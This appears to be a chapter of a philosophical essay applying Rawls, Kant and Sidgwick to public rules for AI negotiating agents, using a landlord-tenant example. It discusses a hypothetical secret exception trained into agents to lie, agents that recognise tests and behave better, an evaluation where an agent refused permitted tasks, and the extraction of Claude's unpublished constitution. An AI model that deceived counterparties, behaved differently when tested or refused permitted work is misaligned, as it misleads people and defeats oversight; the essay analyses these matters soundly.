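Some levels of publicity apply to agents more strongly than others. The requirement in §23 covers every ethical principle, so a rule about honest dealing has to be public whatever its effects. But Rawls proposed the full condition for political justice and acknowledged that it may be less compelling for other moral ideas. The case for also publishing the supporting facts and the justification therefore depends on the argument from widespread effects.

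### Secret moves and secret rules

None of this requires agents to reveal their private information. Poker players all know the rules but can't see each other's hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would make the operation useless, but that doesn't make it unjust. The police can publish the rule that they carry out unannounced raids and keep the date secret.

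The flat example involves several secrets. The table shows which of them an agent could keep from the other side under each rule, assuming everyone knows the rule.

| Possible secret | Unrestricted loyalty | Bounded loyalty | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's upper limit of 1,800 | Yes | Yes, but the agent may not misstate it | From the landlord only, and the rent may reveal it |
| The faulty boiler | Yes, where the law permits silence | No | No |
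| The bargaining strategy | Yes | Yes, if it involves no deceit, manipulation or exploitation | No, because the method of division is the rule |
| An instruction to mislead | The particular instruction, but not the general permission | No, because the rule forbids it | No, because the rule forbids it |

To keep the tenant's upper limit secret without lying, an agent under bounded loyalty must refuse all questions about whether the tenant would pay a given amount, whatever the true answer. Suppose the landlord asks whether the tenant would pay 1,900. If the agent says "no" whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, the landlord can infer "yes" from a refusal. United States agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this practice can pass a publicity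 test, provided people can openly discuss the legitimate grounds for refusing and there are procedural checks.

The shared agent has the opposite problem, because its rule is so simple that each party can work out the other's input from the result. If the rent *r* is halfway between the landlord's floor of 1,400 and the tenant's limit *x*, then *x* = 2*r* − 1,400. A landlord who sees a rent of 1,600 can work out that the tenant reported a limit of 1,800. This doesn't harm the tenant until the lease comes up for renewal. The agent could add random variation to the rent, but then the division would no longer be exactly equal.

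If unrestricted loyalty is the public rule, the tenant in the boiler example knows that the agent may be hiding something, but not whether the boiler has a fault. The tenant can hire an engineer to check, given enough time and money. Under bounded loyalty, the agent has to mention the fault.

The instruction to mislead shows most clearly how moves differ from rules. Under unrestricted loyalty, "Tell this tenant that the landlord won't go below 1,700" is a move and may stay secret, but the permission to give such instructions is part of the rule, so everyone has to know about it. Under bounded loyalty, the same instruction can't count as a secret move, because an agent that obeyed it would be following a different rule from the public one.

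A secret is compatible with a public rule if the rule can state in advance that agents will keep secrets of that kind. For example, a company could publish the rule "Agents keep their principals' limits private". It could also publish "Agents do not deceive counterparties, except when their principals tell them to", but it could no longer call that rule bounded loyalty.

### Kant's test and its limits

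Rawls traces the publicity condition to Immanuel Kant, who proposed a test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails this test if announcing it would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone's opposition. One of Kant's examples is a state that intends to break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake. If it said so openly, other states would avoid any alliance with it.

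"I will hide any fault that a tenant can't detect" fails the test in the same way, because a tenant who heard it would bring an engineer or go elsewhere. "I will not reveal the lowest rent I would accept" passes, since tenants can know the landlord's policy without learning the figure. Kant's test applies to maxims rather than particular acts, so it can permit secret acts.

Whether a maxim passes the publicity test can depend on how generally it is stated. "Tell this tenant that the floor is 1,700" defeats itself if the tenant hears it, but "Advance your principal's interests by any lawful means" does not, although it covers the same lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on work by the legal philosopher David Luban, finds no principled way to fix the right level of generality. Testing very specific maxims rules out harmless police raids, and testing very general ones permits almost anything.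 The problem is smaller for agents than for people, because there is usually a written text that the company trains its agents on, and that text is the obvious thing to test. A company could still word the text vaguely in order to pass.

It is also unclear why a self-defeating maxim should be unjust. If a landlord had to publish a floor of 1,400, tenants would offer 1,400 and the landlord's plan would fail, but nobody would conclude that it was unjust. Luban suggests that failure counts against a maxim only if whatever frustrates it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. A tenant who walks away because a landlord hides faults has such grounds, while one who uses the landlord's floor to bargain just wants a cheaper flat. This seems right, but the test then relies on an earlier judgment about which objections are good.

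Kant warned that passing the test doesn't show that a maxim is just, because people with decidedly superior power don't need to hide their plans. In his discussion of rebellion, a ruler too powerful to resist can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any revolt. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of their maxims will pass.

A company that owned nearly all the flats in a town could announce that its agents will stall until a tenant's old lease has almost run out and then name a price. The tenants would hate this policy but sign anyway. Unrestricted loyalty could likewise survive full disclosure if the people with the best agents were powerful enough not to care what the others thought.

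Rawls's condition deals with the problem better because it is only one part of the choice. The parties know that the principle will be public, but they don't know whether they will own the flats or rent them. So they have to consider living under the announced policy as tenants, and the landlord's ability to announce it safely gives them no reason to accept it.

### Esoteric morality

The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on overall happiness, and Sidgwick noticed that secrecy can change those effects. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded that it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He added that people who hold this view should keep it fairly secret too.

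Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it, but society can safely tell people that celibacy is permissible because most will want to marry anyway. Telling them that they may lie when they like would be dangerous, because their aversion to lying depends on believing it is wrong and would fade once they all thought it permissible. So a few enlightened utilitarians might be right to lie occasionally while the public goes on believing in a stricter rule.

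Suppose a company publishes a rule of bounded loyalty for its agents but secretly trains in an exception. A tenant's agent may overstate how secure the tenant's job is when the tenant is almost certain to pay the rent. Out of a million lettings a year, agents use the exception in 10,000. Each lie saves a letting worth 4,800 a year to the two sides together (400 a month, as with the flat), for a total gain of 48 million a year. If landlords found out, the lies would stop working, and checking every tenant's job at 100 a time would cost 100 million a year. Judged by overall results, the exception is therefore right only while it stays secret.

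In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason, by the theory's own standards, not to embrace it. Embracing a theory means believing it and relying on it in deciding what to do. This definition fits the example, where the landlords are the people who must not embrace the theory.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Williams objected to dividing society into rulers who know the real reasons for a policy and subjects who are told a different story. Luban thinks even this name is too kind and calls the view "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because Sidgwick also wanted to hide the fact that there was anything to hide.

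De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that *consequentialism*, the broader view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, does seem to imply that some acts are right only in secret. In a reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker explains why this implication is hard to avoid. The usual form of the theory evaluates every act by its results, including recommending, praising and blaming, so it can imply that telling a lie is right but recommending it is wrong. Hooker notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to support transparency and to avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances.

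Rawls answers in §29 that if utilitarianism is to be a society's principle of justice, it must work as a principle that everyone knows and accepts. Utilitarians may not increase average happiness by encouraging people to believe in some other principle. If knowing that their society is utilitarian would damage people's self-esteem, that is an unavoidable drawback of utilitarianism. And if people would be happier in a society that publicly followed Rawls's two principles, this is a reason to choose those principles, and utilitarians can't count it in favor of their own.

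This won't persuade someone who rejects the publicity condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that utilitarians in Sidgwick's tradition consider publicity irrelevant to whether fundamental principles are justified. Rawls is also partly answering a different question from de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He wants terms that people can live under together, while they want to know which acts are right. On their theory, a particular secret lie by an agent might be right even though no legislature could offer citizens the secret exception as the rule for their agents. Rawls's question fits the three rules for agents better, because those rules are terms that people would live under.

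Sidgwick's own views also give reasons to doubt the secret exception. He thought that in a community of only enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to tell it, because they would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. Copies of one AI model are about as alike as the members of any community could be, so if one copy finds a lie justified, every other copy that faces a similar case will too. The company therefore has to count every case that fits the exception, as the example does, and 10,000 lies a year are much harder to hide than one discreet person's occasional lie.

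Luban adds that the case for secrecy depends on leaders knowing better than everyone else, and that the way societies select them gives little assurance that they do. A company that profits from its agents' success is not an especially good judge of when the agents' lies serve the general interest.

### Whether people must know why a rule exists

The secret exception is an extreme case. More often, a company or legislature will publish the whole rule, and the only open question is whether people must also know that it is justified by its overall results. Goodin's defence of special duties, applied to agents, justifies partiality in this way, and people can learn of this justification without damaging the arrangement. A tenant who hears that the landlord's agent favours the landlord because doing so serves everyone's interests, including the tenant's, may even feel better about it.

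Some justifications work only if people don't know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think the rulings are just. A company might likewise call its agents fair when its aim is to complete as many deals as possible. Its published rule could be identical to that of a company that cared about fairness.

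The hidden aim still matters because it determines what the company does when the rule is vague or due for revision. Suppose the rulebook bans exploitation, and a new case comes up in which a tenant has misread the notice period. A company that cares about fairness will have its agent point out the mistake, while one that wants completed deals will probably decide that staying quiet isn't exploitation. A tenant who misunderstands why the rule exists will therefore misjudge how the company will apply it.

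Requiring everyone to know the justification would be too demanding. Most drivers don't know why the speed limit on a given road is 50 and not 60, and this does them no harm. Rawls's third level requires only that the justification be available, which is reasonable for a widely followed rule of loyalty. The rule should also still work if people look up the justification. Anthropic's public reasons for honesty seem to meet this standard. Askell and colleagues call honesty a core part of ethics, but they also give the strategic reason that Claude talks to so many people that a few dishonest acts could badly damage trust in it. Readers who learn of this strategic reason have, if anything, more grounds to expect honesty.

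### Published rules and confidential instructions

Companies now publish a good deal about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the need for "a clear public framework" as a reason for having the Model Spec. But the published text is only part of what guides an agent. Businesses that build products on a model, which Anthropic calls *operators*, add their own instructions, which users often can't see. The AI companies also have unpublished instructions. The University of California, San Francisco's page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists what OpenAI has published separately from what outsiders know only through observation and possible leaks.

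Confidential instructions can be legitimate for the same reason that secret moves can. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. A new employee given this odd-looking instruction would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays. Claude should generally follow such an instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but give it less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

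The public document also limits what the secret instructions may contain. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. By default, whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and should not manipulate them with tactics such as false urgency or deceive them in ways that could really harm them. A user who has never seen an operator's instructions can therefore still know what kinds of instruction they might contain, which is roughly what publicity requires.

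Suppose a letting company deploys Claude on its website with the confidential instruction "Do not discuss the heating". A tenant who asks about the boiler should at least learn that the assistant can't help with that question, and a sensible tenant will then ask someone else. If the company gives the same instruction for all its flats, the tenant can't infer anything about this particular boiler from the refusal, but still learns that there is something to check. If the company knows the boiler is failing, the instruction may go too far, because Claude should not follow operator instructions to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests.

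The tenant in this example is a *user*, and so one of Claude's principals, even though the company that deployed Claude is on the landlord's side. If the tenant sends an agent of their own to negotiate by message, the tenant becomes a third party, and those guarantees for users no longer apply in the same form. Claude should still basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and it should still be considerate towards the other side. Few tenants could be expected to know that their protection depends on whether they write to Claude themselves or have an agent do it.

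Anthropic also has guidelines that it uses mainly in training and may not publish widely. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic should be able to explain any such guideline using the principles in the public document, and they expect most of the guidelines to be mundane. Many probably are, like advice on using a particular piece of software. But a guideline such as "Treat faults that cost less than 200 to repair as not worth mentioning" would affect what every tenant could expect from every landlord's agent. It would therefore be part of the rule, however minor it looks, and publicity would require Anthropic to publish it. For the same reason, an operator's instruction that covers 50,000 flats is closer to a rule than to a move.

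Secrecy of this kind may not last. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, which Anthropic had used in training but not published. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Askell quickly confirmed the document was genuine, and Anthropic released the full constitution in January 2026. For a time, people were dealing with a model trained on a text they couldn't read. Nothing suggests that the text was esoteric in Cholbi's sense, since publishing it doesn't seem to have defeated its purpose. But a company that trained a secret exception into its agents would have to expect that someone might get them to reveal it.

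### How complicated a public rule may be

A rule can be publicly known but too complicated for people to understand or use. Rawls says in §23 that everyone must be able to understand principles of justice and use them in their own deliberations, which limits how complex the principles can be and how many distinctions they can draw. In §24 he adds that, other things equal, a conception of justice is better if it rests on markedly simpler general facts and doesn't depend on elaborate calculations. He thinks this favours his two principles over utilitarianism.

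Anthropic's constitution is a hard case for this requirement. Willison puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.5. That is something like 26,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. They also prefer good judgment to strict rules in most matters, and accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and transparent. A tenant can predict less from knowing that the landlord's agent will use good judgment than from knowing that it must disclose faults.

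The tenant's own agent could read the document and explain it in a minute. That would help, but the tenant would then be trusting a program's account of the terms, and Rawls wanted people to be able to use the principles in their own reasoning. A short rule that anyone can remember would be better, such as "Agents may keep secrets but may not deceive, manipulate or exploit", with the longer document as guidance on applying it. The short rule would have to take priority whenever the two conflicted.

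Unrestricted loyalty is probably the easiest of the three rules to grasp, since a counterparty only has to remember that the agent may do anything the law doesn't punish. Bounded loyalty is nearly as short, but people need examples of what "exploit" means before they can apply it to boilers and notice periods. A shared agent that splits the gain equally is also simple, but the rule gets more complicated if it has to specify which of a tenant's troubles should affect the price. The limit on complexity therefore counts against an elaborate version of the shared agent more than against the other two rules. It gives unrestricted loyalty little advantage, because Rawls prefers the simpler conception only when other things are equal.

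## Checking that an agent follows its rule

A tenant who knows the published rule still needs a way to tell whether the landlord's agent follows it. In "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998), the philosopher Andrew Williams argued that a rule is public only if people can have common knowledge of three things: that it applies generally, what it requires in particular, and how far people actually follow it.

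### The dispute between Williams and Cohen

Williams was answering G. A. Cohen, who wanted justice to guide people's choice of work and the pay they demand. On Cohen's view, a surgeon who will operate only for very high pay acts unjustly if the same work at ordinary pay would leave more for the worst-off. Cohen allowed exceptions for a reasonable degree of self-interest and for especially burdensome jobs. Compliance is hard to check, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because outsiders would have to know which of the surgeon's possible jobs does most for the worst-off and whether either exception applies. Williams concluded that Cohen's demand could not serve as a public standard.

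Cohen replied to Williams in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) with the example of a husband who won't wash up because his back hurts. Nobody can measure the backache or add up all the housework each spouse has done, but it would be odd to conclude that there is nothing unjust about women doing more of it for no good reason. In wartime Britain, people expected everyone to "do his bit" although nobody could say exactly how much that was. Cohen thought an honest effort across society was enough. He also attacked the premise of Williams's argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the second part of the book rejects the view that principles of justice are better for being public or stable. Lippert-Rasmussen also questioned Williams's argument in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008), doubting that Rawls held a publicity condition strong enough to support it.

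One possible compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia is to require checking except where compliance burdens people much less than it benefits others. Washing up takes little effort, but admitting that the boiler is faulty could cost the landlord 100 a month, roughly what it saves the tenant, so the exception doesn't clearly apply there. A landlord who gives up that much will also want to know that rival landlords' agents are admitting faults. Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, argues that some duties of justice depend on other people doing their part, although some forms of exploitation may be wrong regardless. If hiding the fault is such a form of exploitation, the landlord can't excuse it by pointing to rivals, but the tenant still has reason to want checking.

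Cohen's reply to Williams is also weaker when applied to rules for agents. Cohen distinguished principles of justice from rules of regulation, which a society adopts to get good results in its own circumstances, and he accepted that practical matters like publicity are relevant to choosing those rules. A rule about what letting agents must disclose is a rule of regulation.

The facts behind the dispute are also different for agents, because their conduct can be tested repeatedly. Nobody can replay the husband's evening a thousand times, with and without the backache, but a tester can put an agent through the same letting a thousand times and change only the boiler. Companies can also write down an agent's instructions and log every message it sends. These measures don't guarantee good conduct, since an agent trained to win good rents may mislead people even if every document it was trained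 on forbids this. A company's good faith doesn't guarantee it either, because an honest effort can still produce an agent that lies.

Williams's third condition is most plausible if it requires only general knowledge of how people behave. We can know roughly how much people litter without knowing who dropped a particular wrapper. It would be useful to know that agents hide faults in 2 lettings out of 1,000, although a tenant with no heating will want to know about their own letting. The second condition may be harder to meet. If careful readers disagree about whether keeping quiet about a notice period is exploitation, no one can count how often agents exploit tenants.

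### Published rules and behavioural tests

An outsider has to start with the published rule. The tenant can learn from it what would count as a breach, and may also gain something to show a court or a regulator. But the rule isn't evidence of how often breaches happen.

Behavioural tests provide some evidence that an agent follows its rule. Under the secret exception discussed earlier, agents lie in 10,000 of a million lettings. If test cases resembled real lettings, 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one lie, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 1,000 cases produced no lies, that would suggest a rate below about 3 in 1,000, but agents could still be lying in up to about 3,000 lettings a year. Testers can also spot lies more easily than tenants can, because they invent the case and so know the lowest rent the landlord would accept and the state of the boiler.

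The main weakness of testing is that it assumes test cases resemble real ones. A company could write an exception to the rule that applies only in circumstances testers are unlikely to try, and capable models sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, tested loyalty in this way for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. Greenwood wrote a contract listing duties that an observer can check, such as disclosing a vendor's commission, and left aside whether the law treats AI agents as fiduciaries. A second file set out what the user had authorised, including purchases of up to $200. Greenwood put these duties and limits in the instructions of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and gave it 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Seven rule-based programs and a second language model scored the replies.

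In the April 2026 run, the judging model passed 33 of the 40 consumer replies and all 7 business replies. In each of the seven consumer replies that failed, the agent refused to do something it was allowed to do. For instance, when a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that valuations were outside its authority.

The perfect scores on narrower duties are weaker evidence than they seem, because some replies passed checks that didn't apply to them. All 47 replies passed the check for offering the user a chance to confirm a purchase, including replies like the one about the Civic, where there was nothing to confirm. Only three scenarios contained a commission that might have influenced the agent, and it passed all three. Greenwood's earlier scoring had given a pass even where there was no commission, which the April version corrected to "not applicable".

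Greenwood acknowledges several limits. The scenarios are hand-picked, nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs, and a language model judging another may share its blind spots. The tests don't cover long dealings, deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, or the harm that many individually loyal agents can together do to a market. Greenwood states that the results do not certify any agent as loyal.

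They also show almost nothing about how the agent treats counterparties. In one scenario, the agent has to negotiate with a seller whose agent is also a fiduciary, but the model passed by describing how it would proceed, without negotiating with anyone. In another, the agent works for a business that owes a customer a refund under state law. The model passed by obeying the law, which an agent under unrestricted loyalty might also do. The study measures loyalty to the principal. To measure treatment of counterparties, a tester could give the agent a fault to hide, vary whether the tenant asks about it directly, vaguely or not at all, and count how often the tenant ends up believing something false.

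### Audits, certificates and attestation

An auditor examines real dealings and can read instructions that a company keeps confidential. In the letting example, the auditor would sample lettings and compare what each agent had on file about the boiler with what it told the tenant. If the logs are complete and the auditor is independent, tenants learn how often agents broke the rule last year.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial penalty. A provider publishes promises in a form that a program can check and puts money in escrow. A user who detects a breach asks a verifier to examine the agent's logged actions, and receives money from the escrow if the verifier confirms the breach. Many agents now leave the relevant facts scattered through ordinary conversation, where a program can't easily check them. This scheme,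 too, is for users. To extend it to tenants, they would need a right to claim, and the verifier would have to read the landlord's logs without revealing the lowest rent the landlord would accept.

With millions of dealings to check, AI would probably do much of the auditing, but it may accept faulty evidence. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports an experiment on computer networks in which two OpenAI models were given 6 valid files of evidence and 24 altered ones, each with a visible defect such as an outdated snapshot. Both models accepted every file. A simple rule-based program rejected all 24 altered files, but it could recognise only the four kinds of defect that the researchers had planted.

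*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that language models also overstate how much of a written rule a verifier can check, and that a newer reasoning model did not solve the problem. The evidence on agents comes from one credit agent and only 24 clauses that actually required judgment, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size. "Do not exploit" also requires judgment, so an automated auditor might report confidently on compliance it cannot assess.

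Certification condenses tests or audits into a mark that a counterparty can look up quickly. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a version in which agents that meet a verifiable standard gain protected access to users' accounts on platforms. Certification appeals most to providers that can comply at low cost, so the mark helps distinguish them from other providers, but the scheme is worthwhile only if the gains exceed the costs of certifying, monitoring and enforcing. A counterparty also has to know what the standard covers. Senator Warner's bill includes a vetting scheme, but a certificate that an agent is loyal to a landlord would do little to reassure the tenant who deals with it.

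With cryptographic attestation, one side can check the other's agent in a single dealing. The company publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the agent's software or instructions. The landlord's agent then runs on secure hardware, which signs a statement that software with that fingerprint produced a particular message. Before agreeing to anything, the tenant's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. The landlord doesn't have to reveal the lowest rent they would accept.

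*Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes a certificate of this kind for agents' actions and lists the practical assumptions behind it, including that the record of what the agent did is complete. One way to ensure this is to give the credentials needed for acting only to the component that carries out approved actions, so that the agent cannot act without being recorded.

For a simple pricing formula, proof of which program ran is close to proof that the price followed the rule. The same proof gives less assurance about a language model. The tenant can learn that the agent was running with the instruction "Do not deceive", but the agent might still mislead the tenant with the true remark about the March service. Attestation is more useful alongside behavioural tests, because it can show that the model bargaining over the flat is the same one that did well in those tests.

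### Proof of what an agent knows and of what it did

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models how different proofs affect a deal. The seller's agent estimates that an item is worth *S* to the buyer, and the buyer's own agent estimates *B*. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the value, and the buyer insists on a share *σ*, but each agent applies its share to its own estimate. They can trade only if

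(1 − *η*) × *S* ≤ (1 − *σ*) × *B*.

Suppose both shares are 10 per cent, the landlord's agent thinks the flat is worth 1,800 a month to the tenant, and the tenant's agent thinks it is worth 1,700. The landlord's agent asks for 1,620 and the tenant's agent will pay no more than 1,530. The deal fails even though both agents follow the same rule of fairness and the landlord would have accepted 1,400.

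*Execution attestation* proves which rule produced the price. It wouldn't make this deal go through, because the agents disagree about the flat's value, not whether the landlord's agent followed its rule. *Signal attestation* proves what information the agent had. If that information persuaded the tenant's agent that the flat was worth 1,800, its limit would rise to 1,620 and the deal would go through at the landlord's price.

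The effect on price can be large. In one of Xie's examples, an item is worth either 1 or 3 with equal odds. The seller's agent reads the value correctly 78 per cent of the time and the buyer's agent 72 per cent, and the buyer insists on keeping 20 per cent of the expected value. If the buyer's agent reads the value as low, it would pay at most about 1.25. Proof that the seller's agent read it as high raises that limit to about 1.73.

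Execution attestation helps when the buyer suspects the seller's agent of breaking its rule. It rules out unauthorised overcharging and keeps the buyer from mistakenly rejecting honest offers. It can also change the instructions that both sides give. In another of Xie's examples, without proof the seller lets its agent seek the higher price and the buyer demands 25 per cent of the value. With proof, the seller restrains its agent, the buyer demands only 5 per cent, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof.

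The buyer's half of that result depends on a narrow range of values. Xie sets the buyer's cost of using the stricter demand at 0.223, and the other figures imply that the buyer shifts only if this cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. If it is lower, the buyer stays strict even with proof, and if it is higher, the buyer is lenient from the start. The example shows that proof can lead both sides to relax, but not that it usually will.

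Sellers may not supply the right amount of proof. If a little more proof adds *s* to the seller's profit, *b* to the buyer's position and *o* to other people's, and costs *k*, the seller stops where *s* = *k*. The total net benefit is greatest where *s* + *b* + *o* = *k*. Sellers therefore supply too little proof if *b* + *o* is positive at the point where they stop, and too much if it is negative.

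Both errors can happen with the flat. Suppose it costs 30 per letting to prove that the landlord's agent follows its published rule. The proof earns the landlord 20 by preventing some failed deals, and saves the tenant 25 on inspections. The landlord won't pay 30 to earn 20, although the proof is worth 45 to the two of them. Now suppose that for the same 30 the landlord can prove what the agent knows about the flat's value, which raises the rent by 50 on a letting that would have happened anyway. The landlord buys this proof and is 20 better off after paying for it, the tenant loses 50, and together they are 30 worse off. A legislator would have better reason to require proof of conduct than to subsidise proof of knowledge.

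*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) also finds, in a model where owners check their own agents, that owners do not always check too little. If every firm checks more, useful output grows and wages rise, which reduces each owner's return below what they expected. Setting aside risks that all firms share, owners can therefore check more than is best. Even then, moving some money from extra AI capacity into checking would raise welfare.

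Xie's paper is purely theoretical and treats restraint as leaving the buyer a share of the value. Under bounded loyalty, a tenant would instead need proof of what the agent said and left out, which is much harder to encode than a price formula. Xie also accepts that no proof of compliance can show that the promised share was fair.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for a counterparty to make even the simpler checks. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (February 2026) notes that the findings cover tools available by December, so they exclude newer products such as OpenAI's dots.

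According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour. Even these evaluations may not cover honesty towards the other side of a deal.

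The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it. Nearly all the agents in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so thorough public tests of these three model families would reveal something about most of the market. But an agent built on a model that did well in those tests could still avoid the subject of heating because of the letting company's own instructions and tools.

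Explicit promises of loyalty are also scarce. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the four companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, even to the user. Companies that build agents on these models could still accept such duties in their own contracts.

The gaps in the AI Agent Index are mostly in safety and in how agents interact with the systems around them, which are the areas a counterparty would want to check. Most agents in the index also don't disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. A tenant who thinks the landlord's agent is a person has no reason to look up its rule, test results or certificate.

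## Whether restraint is stable when everyone has an agent

Even if tenants can adequately check that landlords' agents follow a published rule of bounded loyalty, a landlord can still ask for a looser rule, switch to a provider that offers one, or vote for someone who promises to repeal the law behind it. The rule will last only if the people who live under it continue to want it, or at least continue to find it in their interest.

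Rawls calls this stability and discusses it in §69 of *A Theory of Justice*. One conception of justice is more stable than another if people who live under it acquire a stronger desire to act justly and face weaker temptations not to. Rawls takes the idea from the study of equilibrium, where a system is stable if a disturbance triggers internal forces that return it to equilibrium. Laws and institutions can change a great deal in a stable society, as long as they stay roughly just. With agents, the disturbance might be a few landlords whose agents start bluffing. The rule against bluffing is stable if the other landlords respond by defending it rather than by letting their own agents bluff.

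### How people come to want fair terms

In §75 Rawls sets out three psychological laws, which he regards as tendencies. Children come to love parents who plainly love them. When everyone knows that an arrangement is just, its members come to like and trust one another as they see each other doing their share. And people who have formed such ties acquire a sense of justice once they recognise that just institutions benefit them and those they care about.

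All three laws depend on reciprocity, the tendency to return what we receive, and people can respond only to intentions they can see. If a landlord gives something up for the tenant's sake by mentioning a problem with the boiler unprompted, the tenant will probably be more willing to admit to a scorched worktop when the lease ends. Such trust makes people more willing to do their share, which gives others more reason to trust them. Rawls thinks this process strengthens a just society over time, up to some limit (§76).

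Rawls uses the laws to compare his two principles with the principle of utility (§§29 and 76). In a society that publicly follows the principle of utility, the better-off can tell the worse-off that a larger total justifies their losses. Rawls thinks it would be surprising if the worse-off responded with friendly feelings. The problem is worse under unrestricted loyalty, because tenants would have to grow fond of landlords while watching the landlords' agents mislead them in ways the public rules allow. Under bounded loyalty, friendly feelings are believable, much as tennis players come to like opponents who play hard and call their own shots out. A shared agent treats the tenant's interests better still, but its even split is little evidence of the landlord's own good will.

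A defender of unrestricted loyalty can reply that self-interest is enough to sustain the rule, even if nobody feels any affection for it. That is probably true, but Rawls's test of stability is whether a *just* arrangement produces the motives that sustain it. A bad arrangement doesn't pass that test by lasting a long time because nobody can escape it.

### Fair dealing out of sight

When two agents settle a rent in three seconds, the tenant sees a figure of 1,600 and perhaps a short summary. That figure could have come from two honest agents or from two liars whose bluffs cancelled out, so the tenant learns almost nothing about what the landlord intended.

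People already cooperate in many ways without watching each other comply, as when they file tax returns. Rawls accepts in §72 that a society may be too large for personal ties to form widely, and that a shared allegiance to public principles then holds citizens together. A yearly audit showing that agents hid faults in only 2 lettings out of 1,000 would give people some evidence that others were doing their share. But on Rawls's account, people develop this allegiance through ties they formed in smaller groups. Although families, schools and workplaces will still teach fairness, agents will take away one of the places where strangers practise it. How much that matters is an open empirical question.

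Dealing with a machine may also make people less scrupulous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a study by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. A tenant might therefore tell the landlord's agent a lie they would hesitate to tell the landlord.

What people can learn from an agent's honesty depends on who chooses the rule. If the law makes every agent honest, the tenant has good assurance but learns nothing about the landlord from the agent's honesty. An honest agent is a sign of good will if landlords may choose, but the tenant then has less assurance. A legal minimum that landlords may exceed would provide some of both benefits. For example, the law could require agents to disclose faults, and a landlord could also tell the agent to point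 out that the tenant has misread the notice period.

### Whether the agent needs a sense of justice

Perhaps agents should have the sense of justice, since they now do the dealing. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI could have one without being sentient, but doubts that any present system does. It also doesn't expect the capacity to appear by itself in later models, because developers would have to aim for it when designing and training a system. One requirement for the capacity is persistence. Rawls attributes it to people who exercise it over a complete life, but a copy of a letting agent may run for only a few minutes.

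A rule of honesty is stable only if principals want the rule and their agents reliably follow it. Today's agents can do so without wanting to be just, and tenants have good reason to value that reliability. But principals still need a sense of justice, because they choose the agents, write their instructions and vote on the law. If landlords resent the rule, their agents will behave well only until the landlords find a way to change them. The agents' reliability matters too, because an agent with the goal of a high rent may mislead tenants on behalf of a landlord who would be appalled to hear of it.

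*Artificial Persons* tentatively holds that an agent with a sense of justice and aims of its own would be a person with valid claims, though not necessarily the same claims as a human being. If someone did build such an agent, a rule of loyalty would then have to be acceptable to it as well as to the landlord and the tenant.

### What delegation does to honesty

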